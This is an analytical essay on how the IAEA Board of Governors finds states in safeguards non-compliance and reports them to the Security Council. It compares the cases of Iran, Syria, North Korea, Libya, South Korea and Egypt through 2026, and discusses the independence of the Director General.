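The IAEA's November 2003 report on Iran was "comprehensive and damning", according to Goldschmidt, who headed the department that prepared it. The Board did not make a finding because Iran had struck a bargain with the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany in Tehran the month before. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, and in return the ministers indicated that the Board, not the Security Council, should resolve the matter. The exchange became explicit in a second agreement in November 2004, under which Iran would continue the suspension and the Europeans would not support a referral.

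The threat of a referral was thus useful only as long as the Board had not carried it out. Iran also understood this, and seems to have cooperated just enough at each stage to avoid a referral. Then, in the summer of 2005, a new government under Mahmoud Ahmadinejad decided to resume uranium conversion, the step before enrichment.

The three European governments lost patience and drafted a resolution to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China objected, so the sponsors removed the referral but kept the finding of non-compliance. On 24 September 2005 the Board declared that Iran's failures and breaches "constitute non-compliance", by 22 votes to one (Venezuela), with 12 abstentions. It put off deciding when to report Iran to the Council. ElBaradei's next report, in November, did not mention the finding.

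In November the Board delayed again to allow time for a Russian offer to enrich uranium jointly with Iran on Russian soil. Iran rejected the offer and in January 2006 began removing the Agency's seals at Natanz. On 4 February the Board voted by 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, nearly three and a half years after the opposition group's announcement. The facts that constituted the breach had been documented since 2003. What changed after that was mainly how Iran behaved and how long the Europeans were willing to wait.

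Iran argued that the referral had no legal basis because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any "non-compliance". The literal wording of Article XII.C gives this argument some support, since it begins with inspectors reporting non-compliance. But if the word were essential, a Director General could block the Board by choosing a synonym. Goldschmidt responds that the Board had found Libya in non-compliance and reported it to the Council based on a report that did not contain the word either.

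### Syria

With Syria, the Board had to decide how certain the evidence needed to be. Syria had cleared and levelled the bombed site at Dair Alzour, and inspectors had been unable to check anything about it on the ground since June 2008. Amano compared American intelligence, mainly aerial photographs, with public information, and concluded in May 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor.

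On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Council the same day. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, thought "very likely" was too weak for such an accusation. Hibbs (2011) reports in *The IAEA and Syria* that the safeguards experts were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers in the Secretariat had added the qualification. The Agency had explained this to these governments the month before, but many of them still abstained or voted no. According to Hibbs, their ambassadors mostly described their abstentions as a vote of no confidence in Amano and his inspectors.

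The objection deserves some weight, because the evidence came first from a government hostile to Syria. But requiring certainty would reward a state for demolishing a site and locking inspectors out. The Agency had recognised years earlier that it could never have absolute proof of compliance or of a breach, and had to draw reasonable inferences from what it knew.

### Six cases compared

| Case | Finding | Referral | Gap | Vote on the referral | Security Council's response |
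|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Same resolution | None | 31–1, 3 abstaining | Had already ordered Iraq to disarm in April |
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 | Same day | None | 2 against, 4 abstaining | Called for compliance in May; no sanctions |
| Libya | 10 March 2004 | Same day | None | Adopted without a vote | Welcomed Libya's cooperation in April |
| Iran | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | 133 days | 27–3, 5 abstaining | Demanded a halt to enrichment in July 2006; sanctions in December |
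| Syria | 9 June 2011 | Same day | None | Nearly three to one in favour, many abstaining | None |
| Iran | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 | 454 days | 23–3, 8 abstaining | Action unlikely; Russia and China opposed the referral |

Iran is the only state for which there has been a gap between the Board's finding that it broke its agreement and the referral to the Security Council, and this has happened twice. Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) notes that the 2025 finding came the day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and that the Board needed a separate resolution to refer the case.

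Findlay, writing before the latest votes on Iran, took a steady fall in support for findings as stark evidence that the Board was becoming more political. That may be true, but he had only four votes to compare, and the cases also became harder. Iraq had just lost a war, and inspectors were already uncovering its weapons programme. Syria's reactor had been levelled before any inspector saw it, so even an impartial Board might have split over that case.

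### South Korea and Egypt

In August 2004, while preparing its first declaration under an Additional Protocol, South Korea told the Agency that scientists at one of its state research institutes had used lasers to produce about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium in 2000. Inspectors then learned of undeclared uranium conversion in the 1980s and an early experiment in separating plutonium. ElBaradei called the failure to report this work "a matter of serious concern". On 26 November the Board endorsed its chair's summary, which repeated the concern and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The Board did not adopt a resolution, make a finding of non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council.

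Egypt's case began with documents that Agency staff found in open sources. According to ElBaradei's report of February 2005, Egypt had failed to declare 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride (a compound used in making nuclear fuel), 3 kg of uranium metal and some fuel rods enriched to 10 per cent. It had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium between 1990 and 2003 and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. Egypt said it had been unsure of its duties for small research quantities. The Board again settled for a summary by its chair, and this time did not ask for the report to be published.

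Some of the reasons for leniency were good. The quantities were small, neither case showed signs of military involvement or a policy of concealment, and both governments cooperated. South Korea insisted that its scientists had acted without authorisation, and Egypt's researchers had published some of their work. Findlay argues that the Board needs room to weigh such differences, because an unreported experiment and a hidden weapons programme can break the same clause of an agreement.

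Porter (2009), in *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard*, sees political bias instead. He argues that United States interests explain why the Board treated South Korea, an American ally that had run a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, differently from Iran. The dates do not fit this charge very well. Three days after it closed the South Korean discussion, the Board welcomed Iran's agreement with the Europeans and put off a finding on Iran as well. For ten months, neither country had a finding against it. South Korea's case did end quickly, however, while Iran's stayed open.

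Goldschmidt's criticism is harder to answer, partly because he accepts that Iran's case was much graver. He thinks the Board let South Korea off partly because it had not yet made a finding against Iran, and partly because a referral would have embarrassed a participant in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. The South Korean decision then helped Egypt. He also notes that Iran's undeclared experiments had used about 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride and 30 kg of uranium metal, which was more than Egypt's had used but could also have been considered small.

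Romania's case supports his point better than Iran's does. Romania and South Korea had each come forward about a tiny quantity of undeclared material, yet the Board reported only Romania to the Security Council, for information. If the Board's decisions depended on how serious a case was and how much the state cooperated, the two countries should have received much the same treatment. Those factors are a good reason to make South Korea's referral mild, but they do not explain why the Board didn't refer it at all.

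The lack of a finding also caused a practical problem. Goldschmidt (2009) complained in a later commentary that the Agency's reports had stopped mentioning Egypt, which gave the false impression that the questions were settled. A finding, even one in friendly terms, would have obliged somebody to say when the case was over, as the Board did for Libya in 2008.

### Goldschmidt's proposals

Goldschmidt wanted to make the first steps less dependent on politics. He proposed that the Board treat any special report from the Director General on one country's safeguards as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly stated otherwise. The Board would also revisit the cases of South Korea and Egypt, acknowledge that both had been in non-compliance, and report them to the Council for information only. The yearly safeguards report would name states with unresolved problems, because he had found that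 naming governments often made them more cooperative.

Goldschmidt's larger proposals were for the Security Council to adopt resolutions in advance that would bind all states without singling any out. Under one, a state that the Board had found in non-compliance and that did not fully cooperate would have to suspend enrichment and plutonium separation for a time. Under another, a state that gave notice of leaving the NPT after such a finding would be treated as a threat to international peace and would have to surrender the nuclear materials and equipment it had received under safeguards. Goldschmidt (2008) also drafted a temporary protocol to give inspectors more authority in states that had broken their agreements.

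Deciding in advance is attractive because governments would not yet know whose ally would be in trouble. Russia might accept a general rule when no case was pending, then find it awkward to oppose applying that rule to Syria. But each permanent member could veto the general resolution too, and each can think of an ally it might one day need to protect.

Goldschmidt anticipated one objection to his plan for special reports. If every such report amounted to an accusation, the Secretariat might avoid writing them and put serious breaches in the yearly report, where fewer people would notice. He replied that staff would not risk covering up what might later prove to be a secret programme, and that the Board could always soften a finding, as it had with Libya.

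The Iran case suggests that he was too confident. In the first half of 2005, the Board received no written report on Iran for the first time in two years. ElBaradei, with European support, had decided that oral briefings were enough, apparently to give the agreement with the Europeans time to work. Goldschmidt himself gave the briefings. Nobody covered anything up, but a Director General who wanted to avoid starting an automatic process could easily have done so by replacing written reports with oral briefings.

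Findlay objects to automatic procedures more generally. He doubts that any definition of non-compliance would settle the ambiguous cases, which are the ones governments dispute, and thinks the Secretariat and the Board need to stay flexible. Hibbs is more open to a definition drafted by experts, because without one many governments let unrelated politics decide their votes on Syria. But he warns that a strict definition could stop the Board from acting in an unforeseen case and show a state how to cheat without meeting it.

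Automatic penalties could also make findings rarer. In September 2005, 22 governments voted to find Iran in non-compliance after the sponsors removed the referral to the Security Council. Some of them might well have abstained if their vote had immediately closed Iran's enrichment plants. Goldschmidt's more modest idea is to send the finding to the Council for information when the state has cooperated. This avoids the problem and would have harmed South Korea and Egypt very little.

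### What the Council can do with a case

The Board remains involved in a case after sending it to the Security Council. Inspectors keep working, and the Director General still reports to the Board and often to the Council. The Statute uses the word "report", and the Agency's lawyers dislike "referral" because it suggests that the Board has finished with the matter.

The Security Council can make demands that bind every UN member, impose sanctions and, in the extreme, authorise military action, whereas the Board can do little more than withdraw help. But a Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Any one of those five governments can therefore block action on a case that a majority of the Board has referred.

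The permanent members' votes on the Board are a fair guide to what the Security Council will do. In February 2006 only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela opposed the referral of Iran, and the Council imposed sanctions before the end of the year. Russia and China voted against referring Syria in 2011, and the Council did nothing. Hibbs links Russia's vote to matters unrelated to nuclear issues, namely its good relations with the Syrian government and its anger at NATO's intervention in Libya. Russia and China also opposed the September 2026 referral of Iran, and joined Iran in stating that it "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

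China's conduct in 1993 is a partial exception. China voted against the Board's referral of North Korea but let a mild resolution pass in the Security Council, so a permanent member that dislikes a case may weaken the response without blocking it.

A referral can still matter when the Council will not act. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the IAEA's job is to expose violations, not to enforce the rules, and that its evidence against North Korea made possible the diplomacy that led to the 1994 freeze. This is fair to the inspectors, since the Agency alone could not have made North Korea comply. But much of the exposure happened before the referral, when the Board saw the samples and satellite pictures in February 1993. The referral added a formal accusation based on that evidence.

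If the Council does nothing, the Board has only the penalties in Article XII.C. It can curtail assistance, ask for materials and equipment back, and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights, which takes a two-thirds vote. Findlay observes that the Board has tended to avoid these steps for fear that the state would withdraw from the IAEA, as North Korea did in 1994.

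## What happens when the Director General negotiates and the Board votes on the same dispute?

In Iran's case, the Director General has often negotiated with Tehran for documents and visits while the Board passed resolutions demanding them. The Statute has no rule about whether negotiations or resolutions should come first, or about who decides whether a state's answers are good enough to close a question.

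### ElBaradei's work plan

By 2007 the Board had reported Iran to the Security Council, and the Council had imposed sanctions to make Iran stop enriching uranium, but Iran continued. That August, ElBaradei's staff and Iran agreed on a work plan to resolve the Agency's remaining questions about Iran's past nuclear work, including plutonium experiments, the origin of its centrifuges and a document about shaping uranium metal. The Agency would give Iran all its questions by mid-September, and the two sides would mostly close one subject before opening the next.

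Asking a state to explain its past is ordinary safeguards work, and ElBaradei did not need a vote for it. But his staff also agreed to text confirming that the Agency had no other questions about Iran's past programme and saying that inspections would become routine once Iran had carried out the plan. The plan did not mention the suspension of enrichment that the Security Council had demanded. A few months earlier, ElBaradei had told the *New York Times* that events had overtaken one purpose of that demand, keeping Iran from learning how to enrich. Western governments suspected him of replacing their policy with his own. Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, complained that the IAEA was "not in the business of diplomacy" and pointed out that it had a Board.

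Rice's complaint was partly right. ElBaradei was entitled to decide which questions his own staff still had, but he could not promise that answering them would end the case, because he had no power to withdraw the separate demands of the Board and the Security Council.

Under the plan, the inspectors decided whether Iran's answers were good enough. In February 2008 ElBaradei reported that most of the listed questions were "no longer outstanding at this stage". The exception was a set of documents, many of them from American intelligence, that appeared to describe work on high explosives and on fitting a warhead to a missile. Iran had promised only to study these documents and give its opinion of them. It said they were forged and announced that it had completed the plan. But governments still wanted Iran to stop enriching, and ten days after ElBaradei's report the Security Council adopted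 a third round of sanctions by 14 votes to none, with Indonesia abstaining.

### Amano's road map

ElBaradei's successor, Amano, centred the case on the disputed documents. In November 2011 he sent the Board a detailed account of Iran's suspected weapons work, and the Board voted 32 to two to express concern. Little progress followed until 14 July 2015, when Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. On the same day Amano signed a road map with Iran to settle the questions about its past.

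The road map was mainly a schedule. Iran would send written explanations by 15 August, the Agency would reply with further questions by 15 September, and Iran would finish its part by 15 October. Amano would then give the Board a final assessment by 15 December, "for action by the Board". The Agency and Iran set out how the Agency would examine Parchin, a military site, in a separate confidential arrangement, which angered members of the US Congress. Iranian staff rather than inspectors took the samples there, under a procedure the Agency had agreed to.

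The Security Council endorsed the wider deal and required Iran to cooperate fully so that the Agency could resolve "all outstanding issues", according to the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The six powers had gone further in the deal itself. Before Iran had answered anything, they promised to submit a resolution to the Board "with a view to closing the issue" once Amano delivered his assessment.

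Amano concluded in his assessment of 2 December that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to making a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, that some activities continued afterwards, and that there were no credible signs of any after 2009. He also wrote that the evidence did not support Iran's account of what a building at Parchin had been for. On 15 December the Board noted that the parties had carried out every step of the road map on schedule, and closed its consideration of the matter by consensus.

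In 2015 governments decided that the answers were good enough, although the Director General had told them that at least one was not. This was defensible because the deal gave inspectors much better access to Iran's current programme, and Iran might never have made a full confession. But closing the file caused problems later. In early 2019 inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse site near Tehran that Israel had publicly identified, and found traces of uranium. The Agency eventually concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment there from 2009 to 2018, which includes the months when Amano was writing his assessment. Iran still cites the 2015 decision as proof that the past is settled.

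### Bargaining with a vote in reserve

Soon after Grossi became Director General in December 2019, Iran refused to let inspectors into two sites where the Agency suspected past undeclared work. On 19 June 2020 the Board voted 25 to two, with seven abstentions, to call on Iran to admit them. Grossi flew to Tehran in August and agreed dates for the visits, and inspectors had sampled both sites by the end of September. No later resolution on Iran has had such a good result. The Board wanted access to two places, which Iran could grant without conceding anything else.

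By September 2021 the United States had left the nuclear deal, and Iran had stopped applying its Additional Protocol. That month Western powers dropped a planned resolution after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring and invited Grossi to Tehran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. Grossi soon complained that Iran had broken the agreement by keeping inspectors out of a centrifuge workshop at Karaj.

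When the Board passed a resolution in June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the Agency's cameras. In November 2024 Grossi returned from Tehran with Iran's offer to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The Board passed another resolution a week later. This time Iran retaliated by sharply increasing production of that uranium, but it accepted more frequent inspections at the plant producing it.

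### The finding of June 2025

The Board also asked Grossi in that November 2024 resolution for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of Iran's possible undeclared nuclear material, by spring 2025 at the latest. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Grossi had been reporting on the same questions for years, so the Board was mainly asking for a single account on which it could base a decision.

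The Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which had been part of a structured programme that ran until the early 2000s. Because Iran had not given technically credible answers, the Agency could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stock or kept outside safeguards. Some uranium from old metal-making experiments was also still unaccounted for.

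On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 states abstained and two did not vote, according to DW, which leaves 19 in favour. The resolution, published by the IAEA, used all three legal routes to the Security Council. The Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate was non-compliance, that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and that the situation raised questions within the Council's competence. It then put off deciding when to report these findings to the Council.

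The Board also set out how Iran could end the case. If Iran supplied the information and access, and inspectors verified them, the Secretariat could report the issues as "no longer outstanding" and so "remove the need for the Board's consideration". ElBaradei had used almost the same phrase in 2008, but this time the Board had said in advance that the inspectors' judgment would be enough.

Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment site. It declared a plant at Isfahan to the Agency, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the visit never happened. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency, and the remaining inspectors left in early July.

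Iranian officials blamed Grossi's report and the Board's vote for giving Israel a pretext. The vote may have made the attack easier to defend in public, but probably did not cause it. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said he had ordered preparations the previous November, and President Trump's 60-day deadline for a new nuclear deal had just run out. The finding also does not seem to have ended inspections, since Iran was furious about the vote but still expected inspectors at Isfahan the next morning.

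### The Cairo agreement

Grossi spent the summer trying to get inspectors back. On 9 September 2025, in Cairo, he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites. Araghchi said afterwards that the agreement did not yet give inspectors access to those sites, and that Iran would consider it void after any hostile act, including the return of UN sanctions.

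Britain, France and Germany had already started snapback in late August, a 30-day process to restore the Security Council sanctions resolutions that the 2015 deal had suspended. According to the UN, the Council then failed to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. In the view of the Western powers and the Board's majority, the old resolutions came back into force on 28 September, but Russia and China have never accepted this.

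Grossi could not have prevented it. He could offer Iran discreet visits in a sensible order, but Iran wanted protection from sanctions and bombs, which only governments could give.

The agreement still seems to have helped. On 19 November Grossi told the Board that inspectors were back in Iran and had worked at many of the sites the attacks had missed (IAEA, 2025), though he wanted more engagement from Iran. The next day the Board adopted a resolution demanding that Iran provide "precise information" on its nuclear material and all the access the Agency required, without delay. The vote was 19 to three, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025).

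Accounts differ on what ended the Cairo agreement. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, wrote that the resolution prompted Iran to cancel it formally. According to UNB, Iran had already halted implementation when the sanctions returned. Both accounts can be true, since Iran stopped treating the agreement as binding in the autumn but kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites, then used the Board's vote to end it officially. Because of the resolution, the Agency lost an agreement that Iran was already partly ignoring, and with it the only written procedure for getting back into the bombed sites. No inspector had entered any of those sites during the ten weeks the agreement lasted.

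Each side gave the Board a different account of the cause. Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the Agency, blamed the attacks and objected that the resolution's sponsors had ignored them. Russia's delegation to the IAEA argued in its *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025) that nothing in Grossi's report could be read as a request for a resolution, and that he had not asked for one in person. The Board can act without a request from the Director General, but Russia's point is still important because the person negotiating had not asked for the vote, and the governments that called it could not continue the negotiation themselves.

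The resolution, as published by the IAEA, newly required Grossi to report on Iran's enriched uranium before each quarterly Board meeting, including its location, quantity and chemical form. He also had to send these reports to the Security Council. Iran supplied none of this information, so he could mostly report only that it was missing.

### War and referral

A second war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026, the day after Grossi issued his next report, and again included attacks on nuclear sites. The Board met in March and took no action on the referral. On 10 June it voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, for a resolution calling it "essential and urgent" that Iran account for its material and admit inspectors. The United States, which co-sponsored the resolution, had launched airstrikes on Iran early that day, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog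 board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

The Board made its finding of non-compliance in June 2025, when its resolution used the word "finds". It made no new finding at this meeting. In the 2026 text, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board "recalls" the earlier decision and regrets that Iran has not remedied its non-compliance "over the past 12 months". It also added the missing inspections to the list of things Iran had failed to put right, which may explain why the Arms Control Association mistakenly dates the finding to this meeting and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites.

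Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued in September 2026 that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). That is no defence to a finding made the day before the first bomb fell, about uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain since 2019, though it would be a serious defence to a finding made in June 2026.

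After the June vote, inspections became part of the bargaining over peace. By Iran's account, it signed a memorandum with the United States in Islamabad a week later, and the Americans broke it and resumed their attacks three weeks after that. During those three weeks, Trump threatened to halt the talks if Iran refused inspections, while Iran's foreign ministry denied any immediate plans for them. Bloomberg's *‘War of words’ won’t stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA* (2026) quotes Grossi, by then also a candidate for UN Secretary-General, dismissing this as "a war of words" and predicting that inspections would go ahead. They did not, and his report of 1 September recorded no access to any declared nuclear facility in Iran since June. A few days later he told the Board that the Agency had been "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at those facilities, according to The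 Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It asked Grossi to send the Council the new resolution, the two earlier ones and his latest report. The Council had already been receiving his reports under the November mandate, so the referral gave it the Board's formal accusation but very little new information.

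Support for the Western resolutions rose from 19 votes in November 2025 to 21 and then to 23 in September 2026, while abstentions fell from 12 to ten to eight and the same three states voted no each time. The Board's membership did not change over that period, because the 2026 elections were still to come, so a net four governments that would not criticise Iran in November were ready to report it by September. The votes alone don't establish their reasons, but the most likely one is Iran's complete closure of its sites over the summer, since the attacks, if anything, gave Iran more sympathy.

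As most observers had expected, the referral met opposition from Russia and China, two permanent members of the Security Council that denied there was still a case to discuss. The day after the referral, Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vasily Nebenzya, said Moscow would not allow sanctions to be reimposed "under any circumstances", The National (2026) reported. China and Russia then vetoed an American-backed panel of experts on the sanctions, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). When the Council finally discussed the referral on 27 October, Grossi appealed to Iran to grant access "without any further delay". Russia rejected the legality of the meeting and China criticised American policy, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. At another meeting that year, China had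 argued that the Council's role in the matter ended on 18 October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired, according to a transcript in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation*.

By November the two sides had made little progress. Iran wrote to the Agency that talks on inspections could not resume while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites, though it affirmed a "firm commitment" to full safeguards once conditions allowed. Grossi suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). He also reported that, seventeen months after the cancelled visit, the Agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. At the Board on 19 November, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling", according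 to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Najafi replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect.

### Did the Board politicise a technical matter?

Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement on the day of the referral that it risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) called the draft "a political tool, not a technical document", and said it was sponsored by a country that was bombing the facilities it wanted inspected. He argued that access had become materially impossible, and invoked two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on impossibility of performance and on a fundamental change of circumstances. He also said that the Agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons and had never reported the diversion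 of "one gram" of material.

Farrey (2026), speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, conceded that safety concerns had affected the Agency's work, but said the Agency saw no current technical or safety reason to stay away and was ready to return at short notice. In a second statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four countries called their draft "technical and balanced". They argued that the Statute required the Board to report non-compliance and that the Board had only postponed doing so.

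Iran's weakest argument is that compliance was impossible. Nobody can inspect a site during an air raid, and Najafi was right that the Agency had acted on that basis. But the Board had also asked for written information about Iran's uranium, which Iran could provide without an inspector visiting any site. Two weeks after the vote, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told Fox News that his country was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which means Iran was able to grant access and was choosing to withhold it.

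Iran had a better argument, which Najafi hardly made. Its attackers could use a truthful declaration of where the uranium is to choose targets. Iran has accused the Agency of passing secrets to its attackers, and in November it complained to the Agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. It has not produced proof of a leak. But inspectors are asking a country at war to disclose the location of its most valuable material to an organisation governed in part by its enemies, and the model agreement does not deal with that situation.

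The Board found that Iran had not cooperated over undeclared material, and that the Agency therefore could not rule out diversion. It did not accuse Iran of diverting material, so the point about diversion does not rebut its finding.

The Western reply has a weakness too. If reporting to the Council is a mandatory procedural step, the Board should have taken it in June 2025. By the four powers' own account, the Board put it off at five meetings to give Iran time to change course. This was reasonable diplomacy, but it means the four powers used the timing of the referral to pressure Iran for more than a year, so they can't credibly call the vote a formality.

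Iran, Russia and China are therefore right that the Board acted politically, but this was not improper, because the Statute gives the Board the job of judging states. Their objection would be serious if the Board had changed what the inspectors reported, but none of them has shown that it did. The resolution's sponsorship is a separate issue, because a government could accept Grossi's report in full and still abstain because it did not want to vote for a resolution proposed by a country that was at war with Iran.

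### What the votes gained and cost

| Date | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | What the Director General was working on | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 25, 2, 7 | Visits to two undeclared sites | Inspectors sampled both by the end of September |
| September 2021 | Resolution dropped | Keeping monitoring equipment running | Monitoring continued; Karaj stayed closed |
| June 2022 | 30, 2, 3 | Explanations for uranium traces | Iran removed 27 cameras |
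| November 2024 | 19, 3, 12 | A cap on the 60 per cent stock | More enrichment, but also more inspections at the plant concerned |
| 12 June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Explanations for uranium traces | Visit to the new plant planned for next day; bombing prevented it |
| 20 November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | The Cairo agreement | Iran formally ended the agreement |
| 10 June 2026 | 21, 3, 10 | Return of inspectors | No inspections until September |
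| 9 September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Return of inspectors | One inspection, at the undamaged Bushehr power plant |

Judged only by access, the Board's votes produced a gain once, in 2020. The clearest loss was the removal of cameras in 2022. Since then, it has become much harder to separate the effect of a vote from that of other events, and the largest losses of access followed military attacks. The Agency still had inspectors in Iran after the finding of June 2025 but lost them after the bombing. It had inspectors at undamaged sites that autumn and withdrew them when the next war began. Three days after the referral of September 2026, Iran let inspectors into Bushehr. This access was limited, but it was more than they had had all summer, so the referral at least did not end access entirely.

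The votes did put the Board's view of Iran's obligations on record and stop a long refusal from quietly becoming normal practice. They may also have helped Grossi in ways that are hard to see, since a negotiator can point to impatient governments behind him. But pointing to them works better before a vote than after it, and by September 2026 the Board had used its strongest threat.

Grossi could not promise Iran anything about how governments would behave. Neither could ElBaradei. His inspectors had accepted most of Iran's answers by February 2008, but the Security Council imposed more sanctions days later. Amano's road map was completed because the governments that would vote on it had already agreed with Iran on the outcome of the vote. This meant they had committed themselves to closing the file before they knew the findings. The four powers seem unwilling to do that again. In September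 2026 they told the Board that if Iran changed course, the Board itself would "decide that it has returned to full compliance", although in June 2025 the Board had been content to leave that judgment to the inspectors.

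## How independent are the Director General and the staff of member states?

Governments on both sides of the Iran votes cited Grossi's reports, which were worth citing only if he wrote them independently. Article VII forbids member states from influencing the Director General and staff in their duties. Yet those states choose the Director General, fund the Agency, press it to hire their nationals, and supply some of its most sensitive evidence. Most of this is lawful, and it lets governments affect a report without giving orders.

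### Choosing a Director General

A candidate needs the support of two-thirds of the Board members voting. Under the procedure Rauf described in 2019, the Board votes in closed session and drops the candidate with the fewest votes after each round. When two remain, it votes up to three more times. If neither has won, it holds a yes-or-no ballot on the leader alone and then, if necessary, on the runner-up. If both fail, states have two weeks to make new nominations.

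With all 35 members voting, the winner needs 24 votes, so any 12 governments can block a candidate but no single government can.

Rauf thought the separate ballots on the two finalists encouraged back-room deals. He warned that the process may have become vulnerable to vote-swapping between organisations, promises of senior jobs and all-expenses-paid "technical visits". He also observed that an applicant for a mid-level post at the Agency is selected more rigorously than its Director General.

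The United States tried to deny ElBaradei a third term in 2005. In March 2003 he had told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Less than two weeks later the United States invaded Iraq, giving such a programme as one of its reasons. He later angered Washington again by declining to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran. American officials said that heads of international organisations should serve no more than two terms, but the Agency had no such rule, and Sigvard Eklund had served five terms and Blix four. Rauf, who worked for ElBaradei, calls the episode "political machinations" and recalls that term limits were not under discussion at the time.

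According to Findlay's 2012 study of the Agency, nobody ran against ElBaradei, and many Western governments disliked the American campaign to discredit him. The United States dropped its objection in June 2005, and the Board reappointed him without a vote. He and the Agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October. An American veto would have ended his career at the Agency, but the United States had no veto. To block him under the Board's rules, it needed 11 other governments to vote with it, and it could not find them.

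The two-thirds rule offers less protection when a large state can find allies. In 2002 the United States led a campaign against José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. A special session of its member states dismissed him mid-term by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. The International Labour Organization's tribunal, which also hears cases from IAEA staff, later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The IAEA's Statute contains no procedure for removing a Director General early, and Rauf wanted the Board to write one.

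A government can also gain influence by backing the winning candidate for Director General. Amano, a Japanese diplomat with strong American support, won the 2009 election by 23 votes to 11 with one abstention, the narrowest possible two-thirds majority. In an American cable later published by WikiLeaks, diplomats reported that he saw himself as a neutral party to Iran's safeguards agreement rather than an intermediary like ElBaradei, and that his main task was to carry out safeguards and the resolutions of the Board and the Security Council. In another, from October 2009, they reported his assurance that he was on Washington's side on every important strategic decision, including senior appointments and Iran, though he would have to make concessions to developing countries.

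The first cable describes a respectable view of the job, arguably closer to the Statute than ElBaradei's. The second is hard to defend, even allowing that diplomats like to report success to their capital. Findlay notes that Amano's reports on Iran and Syria were more critical and sceptical than his predecessor's. But Amano also reported in 2015 that there were no credible signs of Iranian weapons work after 2009. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, he continued to report that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, which was inconvenient for Washington. His sympathies probably had more effect on how hard he pressed and what he emphasised than on what his inspectors found.

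Findlay and the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which audits UN bodies, both proposed a two-term limit, but the Board never adopted one. Amano promised in his campaign to serve only two terms, then began a third in 2017. Under a limit, a Director General in a second term would no longer need the Board's votes for reappointment, but might still want votes elsewhere.

### Grossi's other campaign

Grossi's second term runs until December 2027, and he has spent 2026 campaigning to become UN Secretary-General. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that running the IAEA had prepared him to handle complex emergencies (*Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*, 2026). The Security Council chooses the nominee under its usual rule, which requires at least nine votes in favor and no veto (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026).

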